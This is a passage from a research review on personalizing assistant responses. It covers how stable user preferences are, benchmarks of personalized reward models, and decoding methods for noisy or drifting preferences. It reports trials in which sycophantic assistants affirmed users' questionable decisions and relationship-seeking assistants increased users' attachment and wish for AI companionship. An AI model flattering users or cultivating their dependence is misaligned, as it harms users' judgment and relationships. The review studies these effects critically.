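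In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) later corrected for this bias and estimated an average ICC of 0.013 for the word-count scores of the five main personality traits, so only about 1% of the variance lies between people. The two results agree, since a true ICC of 0.013 would appear as about 0.26 without the correction. With an ICC of 0.26, averaging three posts per person would be enough for half of the variation in people's averages to reflect lasting differences, but with 0.013 it would take about 76.

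The corrected figure shows that a single post, scored this way, reveals almost nothing lasting about its author, though people may still have stable personalities. Some effects of context appear to be real, since both methods found more anxious language in a community about suicide and more concern with security in one about personal finance. But these effects describe what people in general write there, and none of the scores measure which responses anybody would prefer. A person who sounds anxious in one place and confident in another might want brief answers in both.

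### Identity as a state

Harry and Feng base a theory on this instability. They argue that a person has several identities, such as parent, employee and friend, and that the situation determines which one is active. The same person may be formal with colleagues and joke with friends at dinner. On this view, simulating a person requires knowing their stable traits, their active identity and the situation. A persona, meaning a fixed written description, leaves out the active identity.

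They are mainly interested in how one person's response to a situation differs from other people's. If $Y_{p,c}$ is the behavior of person $p$ in context $c$, this is

$$R_{p,c} = Y_{p,c} - \bar{Y}_{p} - \bar{Y}_{c} + \bar{Y}$$

where $\bar{Y}_p$ is the person's average, $\bar{Y}_c$ is the average in that context and $\bar{Y}$ is the overall average. Suppose users rate how much warmth they want out of 10. A user who averages 4 wants 7 in conversations about family, where the average user wants 6, and the overall average is 5. The result is 7 − 4 − 6 + 5 = 2, so family conversations raise this user's wish for warmth by two points more than they raise other people's. A developer who wants context-bound profiles for individuals needs these differences to be sizable and repeatable.

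Harry and Feng prove that a fixed persona can't reproduce the part of $R_{p,c}$ that is specific to the person rather than typical of similar people, no matter how detailed the persona or how large the model. The proof assumes that the persona contains no information about that part, and that the contexts in which someone appears don't reveal it either. The first assumption is reasonable for a persona built from age, income and a few traits, but much less reasonable for a profile fitted to a user's own choices in several contexts. Harry and Feng agree that such a profile could break the assumption. EXACT's record of past choices is a profile of this kind, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it could reproduce the person-specific part.

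To test the idea, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 play each of the 1,667 Reddit users in three ways.

| What the model received | Variance between people | Correlation with the real person's particular response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed persona | 91% | 0.026 |
| Fixed persona and the name of the community | 80% | 0.025 |
| An identity chosen to suit the person and the community | 29% | 0.004 |
| Real posts | 1% | |

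Choosing an identity made the simulated people vary more from one context to another, as real people do, but their variation didn't match that of the specific people they simulated. The correlations were near zero in all three conditions, and the test could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.04. Much of the variation in the real posts is presumably error, so even a perfect simulation would have produced a correlation far below 1.

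A second test used a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States about advertisements for a medical trial. In the survey, trust in the healthcare system changed how people responded to an advertisement about blood pressure, and all six estimated effects were in the same direction. The simulation with identities matched the direction of two of these effects. The fixed persona matched five, but adding one sentence about the advertisement's theme reduced this to none, so the five matches look like luck. Neither test shows that identities explain an individual's behavior better than fixed traits do.

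The high figures for fixed personas matter more for personalization than the theory does, because many of the tests that support lasting profiles used language models playing personas. These simulated users seem to behave much the same way everywhere, even when nobody has programmed them to.

### What Personalized RewardBench measures

Two other projects seem to show large personal differences, and one could read them as evidence against the null result. In the first, *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the list and another that deliberately avoided it. A reward model passes if it scores the first response higher.

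The best reward model scored at most 76% in any of the three subject areas. Given the list, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. Ma and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to infer personal preferences.

However, the reward models in the main test received no information about the user, so the 76% measures how often they can pick the right response by judging what anybody would want, not how well they personalize. Human raters also scored the rejected responses somewhat lower for general helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0), which gave the models another way to identify the preferred response. The 98% is unsurprising for a model given the list from which the responses were written.

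The benchmark contains only one question per user, so it can't show whether anyone's preferences carry over to another question. Many of the preferences may be specific to the question. In one example, a user asking about a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which the same person would be unlikely to want in an answer about films.

The closest thing to a test of stability is whether a user's past questions help predict which responses they prefer, as they should if preferences carry over. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of personalized reward model and tested each in three subject areas, with and without information drawn from this history. The information raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons when the models used a larger language model, but in only 5 of 15 when they used a smaller one. Giving the raw history to ordinary reward models made them less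 accurate. A model trained to turn the history into a list of likely preferences recovered the loss and often did better than using no history. This suggests that past questions contain some useful information, but a user's interest in a subject could produce the same benefit without any stable taste in how responses are written.

Personal information may also affect reward models' scores in ways it shouldn't. Harry and colleagues gave three reward models identical responses along with different psychological profiles. The profile of a distressed user raised one model's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered another's by 1.12.

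### Individual rankings on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare anonymous responses from two models, and their votes are used to produce a public ranking. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times. They then calculated how closely each person's ranking matched the overall one, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

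The average correlation was 0.43 when the researchers used Elo ratings, which change slightly after every vote, but only 0.04 when they fitted the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide to what most individuals prefer.

But rankings based on so few votes would disagree even if everybody had the same taste. Suppose all users agreed about the models, and the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points. A user with 59 votes, about the average, would see each model only about six times, and their ranking would correlate with the true one at about 0.56. For a user with 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.40. The observed 0.43 is close to what random error alone could produce.

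The gap between the two methods also suggests error. Both used the same votes from the same people, so differences in taste can't explain why one correlation is ten times the other. The Bradley-Terry method probably becomes unstable with so little data. A model that won both of its only two comparisons could receive an extremely high strength, whereas its Elo rating would rise by at most 64 points. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but this is less likely.

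Comparing a person's ranking with everyone else's doesn't test whether that person's preferences are stable. To test stability, one would split each person's votes in half at random, rank the models separately from each half, and check whether the two rankings agree more closely with each other than with rankings from other people's halves. Splitting the votes by topic instead would show whether a preference for one model carries over from programming to fiction, for example. Either comparison would need many people with several hundred votes each to be informative, and the most active person in the sample asked 380 different questions.

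## How preferences change over months, and how much the assistant contributes

A profile that works across topics can still go out of date. To find out how quickly, researchers have to ask the same people about the same preferences several times, and few have done so for long. The most detailed recent data come from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models notice that a user's preferences have changed. The best of 25 models got 53% of the questions right. To make the simulated users in the test realistic, the researchers first followed real people.

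### Everyday preferences over 13 weeks

In this study, 160 people took seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, exercise, risk and planning, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey, they said whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

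Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this standard (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average, but this average couldn't have been below 3 because smaller changes didn't count.

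Ratings also change without an event, so the 17.5% means little without a comparison. Li and colleagues don't report how much the 52 regular preferences changed between surveys, and they left out events that participants delayed or cancelled. The design therefore can't separate an event's effect from random error or from anything else that happened in the same two weeks.

The results at other thresholds provide a rough check on whether random error alone could explain the movement. If the error were equally large for everyone and independent from one rating to the next, a standard deviation of about 0.9 points would match the observed share of events at a threshold of two points, but not at the other thresholds.

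| Smallest move that counts | Share of events observed | Share expected from equal random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 87% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 46% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 4% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 0.1% |

Large moves were much more common than this kind of error would produce, and they clustered in certain events. Some events may really have changed people's preferences, but careless participants could produce the same pattern. Someone who picked ratings at random would meet the three-point standard 77% of the time, so one such participant in five could produce most of the 17.5%. The surveys included attention checks, which makes that much carelessness less likely.

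The released data would support a better test, because participants kept rating the six preferences in later surveys. If a three-point move was only random error, the next rating should reverse about half of it on average, since the errors in the two original ratings would have been about equally large and in opposite directions. If the event changed the preference permanently, the next rating should stay at the new level. People whose events were cancelled could also serve as a comparison group, although they may differ from people whose events went ahead.

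Participants also forecast their own ratings for the remaining surveys. Li and colleagues suggest using these forecasts to test for projection bias, people's tendency to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones. They don't report how accurate the forecasts were. A test would need to check whether ratings moved in a consistent direction that participants failed to predict, because random error alone would make actual ratings vary more than the forecasts.

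*Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) shows how a comparison group can help separate real change from random error. It uses an Italian household survey that was under way when an earthquake struck in 2009. People in the affected area who were interviewed in the weeks after the earthquake described themselves as less patient about money than people interviewed earlier that year, and they still did in 2011 and 2013. The same gap appeared when they were compared with people in another area. Random error should affect both groups equally, so it can't easily explain a gap that opened at the time of the earthquake and lasted for years.

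The participants in the HorizonBench study were also unusual. About 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40. Their preferences concerned daily life rather than how an assistant should write. Li and colleagues used the 17.5% figure to decide that life events would change their simulated users' preferences 15% of the time. If much of that 17.5% is noise, the simulated users' preferences change too often.

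### Getting bored, finding out and wanting something else

Because the events were new experiences, some of the changes in ratings may not have been changes in taste. Someone who rates climbing highly, tries it for the first time and then rates it lower may enjoy the same things as before and have only learned what climbing is like.

Something similar can happen with an assistant. A user who liked its jokes in March but doesn't in June may have heard too many of them, which psychologists call habituation. Or the user may want the same thing from a reply as before, but have learned that jokes make it slower to read. Or the user may now want a different kind of relationship with the assistant. The assistant can influence all of these changes, but a bored user may enjoy jokes again after a break, whereas one who has learned that they slow down reading probably won't.

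Learning and influence are hard to separate when a user started with no firm preference. Reviewing earlier research, Kanwal and Tran note that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain, and that the change happens through learning and inference. For example, a user who has never thought about warmth might accept twenty warm replies and conclude that they must like warmth.

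Randomized trials can at least show whether the assistant caused a change. Four recent trials followed people over several days or weeks: *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), and *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026).

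| Trial | People and duration | What the researchers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 UK adults, 20 conversations over four weeks | How strongly the assistant sought a relationship, the kind of topic, and whether it remembered earlier conversations |
| Shi and colleagues | 981 adults, daily conversations for 28 days | Personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, and text or voice |
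| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults, 12 conversations over three weeks | An assistant that agreed with the user, stayed neutral or challenged the user, or no assistant |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 adults, five daily conversations | Personalization from a survey, personalization from earlier conversations, or none |

### Warmth loses some of its appeal

Of the four trials, the one by Kirk and colleagues is the most informative about response style. They adjusted the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 70B to create five versions, with manners ranging from cold and formal to sociable and eager for a relationship. The most sociable versions joked, expressed emotions and showed interest in the user. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, then rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

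After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so the rise accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

An estimate of how much warmth adds to engagement, based on the first conversation, would have been nearly three times too large for the end of the month. This is a serious problem for methods that fit a profile to a new user's first 10 or 20 choices, because users make those choices when warmth appeals to them most. If the trend continued in a straight line, the effect would disappear after about 30 sessions, although it could well level off before then.

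The two kinds of assistant didn't differ in how helpful people found them at any point in the month. First impressions were misleading about how pleasant the assistant would be to talk to, but apparently not about how useful it would be.

The most relationship-seeking version was also less appealing than a moderate one. In a profile made of preference weights, the reward always rises with an attribute the user likes, so strong steering toward warmth could push the assistant past the level the user enjoys most. To avoid this, the developer would need to add a term that makes the reward fall at high levels of warmth.

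The earlier example of a user who came to love warm replies assumed that people come to like whatever they are used to. In this trial, people with cold assistants did, but people with warm ones enjoyed them less over time. If this pattern holds more generally, the feedback loop would tend to correct itself when an assistant becomes too warm, but could still reinforce a brisk style.

This application is tentative because people rated only the version they had. A drop from 65 in the first week to 60 in the fourth might reflect higher expectations. Someone who has tired of a warm assistant might also still prefer it to a cold one, which could be tested with pairwise comparisons at the start and end of the month. The trial also doesn't show whether people had become bored with the friendliness or had decided that it was shallow. A follow-up after a few weeks without the assistant would help separate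 the two, since boredom should fade.

An older study by Croes and Antheunis found a similar decline. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a chatbot seven times over three weeks liked it less and confided in it less as time went on. The study had no second conversational style for comparison, so the decline could reflect the chatbot's limits more than people's tastes in conversation.

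### Enjoying it less but wanting more of it

While the relationship-seeking assistants in Kirk and colleagues' trial were losing some of their appeal, some signs of attachment to them grew. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Averaged over the month, sadness was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking assistants than with relationship-avoiding ones. It rose for everyone, and faster with relationship-seeking assistants, but most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Some of it may therefore be a reaction to the end of the study rather than gradual attachment.

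At the end of the month, people who had used relationship-seeking assistants rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), after adjusting for their answers at the start. Talking about personal wellbeing instead of politics raised this rating by 7.5 points. Because Kirk and colleagues assigned the assistant and the topic at random, this is good evidence that the assistant influenced what people wanted. In a separate study with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, neither difference was statistically significant a month later.

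Wanting companionship from an AI is different from wanting it to write warmly. Someone could decide to talk to an AI about their problems more often and still want short answers. Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked people how warm, sociable and humanlike an ideal assistant would be. Asking them again at the end would directly test whether using a warm assistant makes people want a warmer one.

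Kirk and colleagues also found that, over the month, 23% of participants became sadder at parting while enjoying the assistant less, which they describe as a sign of dependency. That percentage is hard to interpret alone, because if both trends were pure noise, about a quarter of people would show each of the four possible combinations. The comparison between randomized groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. The evidence for this difference isn't strong (one-sided p = 0.025).

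### Choosing an AI over a person

Shi and colleagues asked more directly whether talking to an AI makes people prefer it to a human. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

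70.1% of the 529 people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that people tend to stay with whichever partner they have just had.

Talking to an AI for five minutes seems to have had little effect on people's preferences. Among those who did so, 67.7% had already said they would prefer an AI, and that share rose by only about two points afterward. Among those who talked to a person, the share preferring AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. Most of the difference between the groups therefore seems to come from people discovering that they liked talking to a human. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the later question specified a human "stranger", which could have made the human option less attractive.

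People's beliefs also changed in a way that looks like learning. After talking to an AI, they rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. People who talked to a human rated them 1.2 points less judgmental than expected. A user who has always wanted a supportive, nonjudgmental listener could switch conversation partners after either experience, even though their preferences hadn't changed.

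In the experiments, participants said what they would choose in future immediately after the conversation, so the effect might not have lasted. In the month-long trial, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the month, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues.

| Assigned topics | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
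|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The share choosing AI rose by about 13 percentage points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, and the share choosing a human fell by about 9 points more. In the open-ended group, only the increase for AI was clearly larger than in the non-personal group. The trial had no group without an assistant, but the non-personal group can partly serve as a control. Its answers hardly changed, so neither the passing of a month nor answering the question twice seems to explain the shift.

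Participants could select more than one option, so they could choose both AI and a human. Even in the personal group, 72% still selected a human at the end. Some of the shift may be people adding AI as a source of support rather than replacing humans with it, though the decline in human choices suggests some replacement too.

The groups also differed at the start, although random assignment should have made them similar. Initially, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a thousand. One possible cause is that the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed surveys or daily tasks. People who didn't want to discuss personal matters with an AI every day may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group,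 leaving those most open to it. Shi and colleagues adjust for people's initial choices, but those who stayed might also have been more likely to change their minds.

People were also more likely to choose AI afterward if it had often validated their feelings. This is weaker evidence that the AI influenced their choice, because the study did not randomly assign the amount of validation, and people who share more problems will receive more of it.

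The result for open-ended topics matters because open-ended conversation is closest to how people normally use an assistant. A worker who asks for help with a tense email may start complaining about a colleague, receive a sympathetic reply and return later for more sympathy. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that much emotional use begins this way, without the user deciding to seek a companion.

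### Agreement and satisfaction with other people

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Ibrahim and colleagues tested how repeatedly getting personal advice from a sycophantic assistant affects people. They instructed GPT-4o to affirm whatever the user thought, to present several perspectives neutrally, or to question the user's views. The topics involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could plausibly do harm.

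Over the three weeks, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a small effect (0.20 standard deviations). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group didn't spend less time with other people.

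The comparison with a neutral assistant can't establish that sycophantic AI reduced satisfaction, although the paper describes the result that way. The neutral assistant might instead have raised satisfaction, perhaps by helping people see a friend's side of an argument. A group with no assistant could settle this, but people in that group took only the first and last surveys, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured social satisfaction in the weekly ones.

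Participants also rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They generally preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and persisted across the three weeks. If each conversation had pushed people further toward AI, the difference should have kept growing. It looks more like participants quickly judged that the sycophantic assistant was good to talk to, though a longer trial might find a slower change as well.

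Some evidence suggests that the appeal of agreement fades less than the appeal of friendliness. Participants reported feeling more understood by the sycophantic assistant as the weeks passed, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial that feeling declined for every version of the assistant. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so the difference may not be due to agreement. Still, it is risky to assume that users will tire of every pleasant quality in an assistant.

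The satisfaction and advice results concern people's relationships and their reliance on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues measured preferences for response style in a separate experiment. 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they weren't more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

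A developer fitting a profile to choices like these would conclude that most users want agreement, which may accurately describe what they enjoy after three turns. The three-week trial suggests that they would keep finding such an assistant pleasant. But a style profile doesn't record how satisfied users are with their friends, so the developer couldn't tell from users' choices if that satisfaction fell.

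### How much personalization adds

Frequent use of an assistant may change people whether or not it adapts to them. Akbulut and colleagues compared personalized and non-personalized assistants over five days of conversations about relationships. One version received a summary of the participant's survey answers about their personality, hobbies and life. Another received summaries of the previous days' conversations. A third received no information about the participant.

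How competent and useful people found the assistant, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use rather than with personalization. Personalization did affect some attitudes and behavior around seeking advice and sharing information. The study had no group without an assistant, so the changes over time could also reflect growing familiarity with the questions or with the study itself.

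Kirk and colleagues likewise found that remembering earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful an assistant was. Participants did notice the memory, rating the assistant's recall at 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 33 without it. Memory made the assistant seem about 3 points more like a friend than a tool, whereas the relationship-seeking style had an effect of 14 points.

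Neither trial tested the kind of personalization that a decoder with preference weights provides. Both gave the assistant facts about the person, but neither estimated how much warmth or brevity someone wanted and then steered toward it for weeks. Kirk and colleagues held a style constant for a month but assigned it at random. People who would have chosen a warm assistant may tire of it more slowly than people who were assigned one, in which case the average decline would exaggerate how quickly people tire of a personalized style.

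## How personalized decoding can handle noise, contradiction, drift and influence

A system has to produce the next reply even when its developer can't tell why a user's choices disagree. Researchers have tested several remedies for noise and drift, though mostly on simulated users or recorded choices. They have tested fewer remedies for contradiction, and most safeguards against influence remain proposals. The remedies can also conflict. For example, averaging over many old choices reduces noise but makes a profile slow to reflect changes in the user.

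### Keeping track of uncertainty

Most methods store one number per attribute, so the decoder treats a weight of 0.7 the same way whether it comes from 5 choices or 500. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, store a distribution instead. Their method turns each past choice $i$ into an estimate $\mu_i$ of the user's preferences with a variance $\sigma_i^2$, then combines the estimates:

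$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

If one choice suggests a value of 0.9 with a variance of 0.25, and another suggests 0.1 with a variance of 1, the first choice is clearer and counts four times as much. The combined estimate is 0.74 with a variance of 0.2.

The method then describes the user as a mixture of shared styles and makes less confident predictions when those styles disagree. Suppose a user's weights are split evenly between two styles. One scores a response 3 points above the alternative, and the other 1 point below. The average difference is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the user picks the response. Lee and colleagues divide this average by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance of the difference across styles. Here $v$ is 4, so the prediction falls to 65%.

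The method correctly predicted 61.8% of recorded choices from PRISM, compared with 60.1% for one reward model shared by everybody. Calibration improved more, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. But Lee and colleagues compared the method's calibration only with the shared model's, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from storing a distribution rather than a single personal estimate.

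The variance formula also doesn't account for whether a user's choices agree. Two choices, each with a variance of 0.25, give a combined variance of 0.125 whether both suggest 0.9 or one suggests 0.9 and the other −0.9. Contradictory choices can therefore produce an estimate near zero with low variance.

A good measure of uncertainty helps in deciding how much to rely on other users' preferences and what to ask next, but it doesn't directly change what the decoder should write. Reward is a weighted sum, so expected reward depends only on the average weights, and the steering rule produces the same text for a precise estimate of 0.5 as for an uncertain one.

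### Borrowing from other users

When a user has made few choices, a developer can pull their weights toward the population average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If $\hat{w}_u$ is the estimate from the user's own choices, $s$ is its standard error, $\bar{w}$ is the population average and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of weights across users, the combined estimate is

$$w = \frac{\hat{w}_u/s^2 + \bar{w}/\tau^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

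Suppose the average weight on brevity is 0.3, weights vary across users with a standard deviation of 0.4, and one user's choices give an estimate of 0.7. After 20 comparisons, when that estimate has a standard error of 0.47, combining it with the average gives 0.47. After 200 comparisons, the combined estimate is 0.65. If users differed less, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the combined estimate after 20 comparisons would be 0.32. Since Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights predicted no better than shared ones, it may often be appropriate to shrink personal estimates strongly toward the average.

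Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested a version of this on simulated students. Each student asked 24 questions and, for each, chose between answers in two of six teaching styles. The researchers measured how far the answers fell short of the student's favorite, excluding the shortfall that is unavoidable when showing two different styles. Learning from earlier students reduced the remaining shortfall by 23% to 26%, compared with learning about each student from scratch.

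Pulling everyone toward one average gave mixed results. In a group built from eight hand-written profiles, a method that did this removed 23% of the shortfall that random style choices would cause, while learning about each student separately removed 30%. With only eight profiles, the average may not describe anyone. In two groups with more varied students, the same method removed 37% and 38%, against 27% and 28% for separate learning. Learning how widely students differed, as well as their average, helped Puech and colleagues' own method. Replacing the learned population with one tight cluster raised the shortfall by 9% to 30% in the three groups.

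Their method also includes a check that other developers could copy. It uses information from other students only if doing so has predicted earlier students' choices better than learning from each student separately. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, removing this check made the shortfall 13% larger than with no sharing. A developer could also apply the check in reverse, using personal weights only once they predict better than shared ones. For most of Eldagla and colleagues' users, personal weights would not have met that condition.

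A language model played the students, and the researchers assumed that the students' preferences stayed fixed during a session, so these results show that the method works under that condition. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons as they thought the described students would. The model agreed with each of them about 73% to 74% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time.

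### Choosing comparisons as the user works

A developer can also reduce noise by asking better questions. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this during ordinary use, without a separate questionnaire. A fixed base model writes two responses side by side, token by token. One response follows the current estimate of what the user likes. The other also favors tokens whose effect on the reward is uncertain, so that the user's choice between them is informative. After each choice, T-POP retrains a small neural network that scores responses for this user.

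GPT-4o simulated users who preferred creative, verbose, concise or uplifting text. The responses improved most in the first 20 rounds and were best after 40 to 60 rounds. On average, a separate reward model scored them 14.7% higher than responses from the strongest earlier method.

To test robustness to noise, Qu and colleagues reversed some of the simulated user's choices at random.

| Share of choices reversed | Score of the resulting text |
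|---|---|
| None | 0.656 |
| 10% | 0.656 |
| 30% | 0.649 |
| 50% | 0.610 |
| 70% | 0.553 |
| 90% | 0.493 |
| No training on choices | 0.451 |

They conclude that T-POP tolerates moderate noise, and the drop is small when 30% of the choices are reversed. The result at 50% is odd, though. When half the choices are reversed at random, they contain no information about what the user wants, yet more than three quarters of the improvement over the untrained version remained. Even with 90% reversed, the text scored higher than without training.

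Training must therefore raise the score partly for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences. Perhaps the scoring model rewards some feature that the trained network encourages regardless of the user's choices. This makes the 30% result less impressive, because the score could stay high even if the method had learned much less about the user. A better test would be to train T-POP on the choices of someone who wants verbose text and check whether the score for conciseness falls.

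### When to average, separate or ask

Averaging contradictory choices is reasonable when most of the contradiction is random error or the user's preferences differ only slightly between contexts. In the earlier example with 10 choices from work and 10 from home, a single weight gave less total error unless the two true weights differed by more than about 0.95. Separate profiles are better when the difference is large, there is enough data, and the prompt shows which profile applies, which EXACT's retrieval depends on. If the difference is large but the prompt doesn't show which profile applies, the assistant should consider asking the user.

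Whether to ask the user about a preference depends on how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose answering a question takes the user 10 seconds, and an unwanted reply wastes 60. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of writing the wrong kind of reply is more than one in six. If the answer would also prevent the same mistake on the next nine requests, the threshold falls to one in sixty. But asking wastes time if the user has no preference, because the answer will be as arbitrary as the choices that prompted the question.

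*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle contradictions that stored information can't resolve. In some of its 541 cases, the right answer depended on context the user hadn't mentioned. In others, the user kept adopting and abandoning a habit, or different sources disagreed. Two language models scored the responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including whether the assistant noticed the conflict and whether it asked for the missing information.

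All five models scored lowest on asking the user questions. This was clearest when a user's habits kept changing. The models averaged about 3.5 there for describing the history accurately, but about 0.7 for asking. They could recount that someone had started and dropped an exercise routine several times, and still recommend a routine as though the latest attempt would last.

Simple rules didn't solve the problem either. Following the majority of stored memories produced a tie in 28% of the context cases, and in 71.5% the majority led by at most one memory. Yang and colleagues had the model decide whether to commit, give a conditional answer, ask, verify, wait or suggest a reversible trial before writing its reply. Claude Sonnet 5 improved, but Gemini 3.1 Pro improved in some respects and got worse in others. The scoring rewarded asking and hedging, so a rule that always commits would have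 scored badly even if users had liked its answers.

Some memory systems lose a contradiction before the model can deal with it. In an example from *SubtleMemory* (2026), a user named Julian has said both that he likes nature documentaries for unwinding and that he finds them boring and never chooses them. The assistant has to fill in a hotel's media-preference card, and the accepted response is to leave the setting blank and ask him. With one memory system, GPT-5.4 left documentaries off the card and sent it. With another, it claimed that Julian had no stored media preferences. When it was given the original facts, it correctly asked.

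In Yang and colleagues' tests, four memory systems preserved the full contradiction in 46% to 92% of cases. A profile made of preference weights preserves none of it, because opposite choices cancel out. Developers could avoid this by keeping the original comparisons, with their prompts and dates, alongside the weights. They could then check whether a weight near zero means indifference or two strong, opposing preferences.

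Filtering what goes into the profile may prevent some contradictions. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects response variety, excludes passing moods and one-off requests when it collects stable preferences. A decoder's profile could similarly leave out "keep this one short, I'm on a train". But the same filter also excludes requests about tone, length and formatting, which a style profile should include. A developer would have to adapt the filter and then test whether the filtered profile predicts later choices better.

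### Giving old choices less weight

The usual way to follow drift is to discount old comparisons. In the weighted regression below, comparison $i$ has $a_i$ newer comparisons after it, $\gamma$ is a factor below one, and $\Delta r_i(w)$ is how much higher the chosen response scores than the rejected one under weights $w$:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \sum_i \gamma^{a_i} \log \sigma\big(\Delta r_i(w)\big)$$

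With a factor of 0.95, the latest comparison counts fully, the one before it counts 95%, and one from 20 comparisons ago counts 36%. The weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, however long the user's history is, so the profile has an effective memory of about 20 comparisons.

A shorter memory follows changes faster but increases random error. The table uses the earlier example of a user whose weight on brevity is about 0.7 and who compares responses that differ by one point. The last two columns combine random error with the error from lagging behind a steady change.

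| Discount factor | Effective memory | Error if taste is fixed | New choices needed to outweigh old ones | Error if taste moves 0.01 per comparison | Error if taste moves 0.001 per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.49 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.34 | 14 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.15 | 69 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

A factor of 0.95 is the best of the three for fast drift, but it nearly doubles the error when drift is slow. A developer therefore needs some idea of how quickly preferences change before choosing a factor, and evidence on how quickly they do is limited.

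Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, introduced this kind of discounting to direct preference optimization, a common way to fine-tune a language model on comparisons. They simulated drift over 100 time steps, for example by taking the earlier preferences from one reward model and the later ones from another. Discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points when the change was large and recent, and it did not reduce accuracy when preferences stayed the same.

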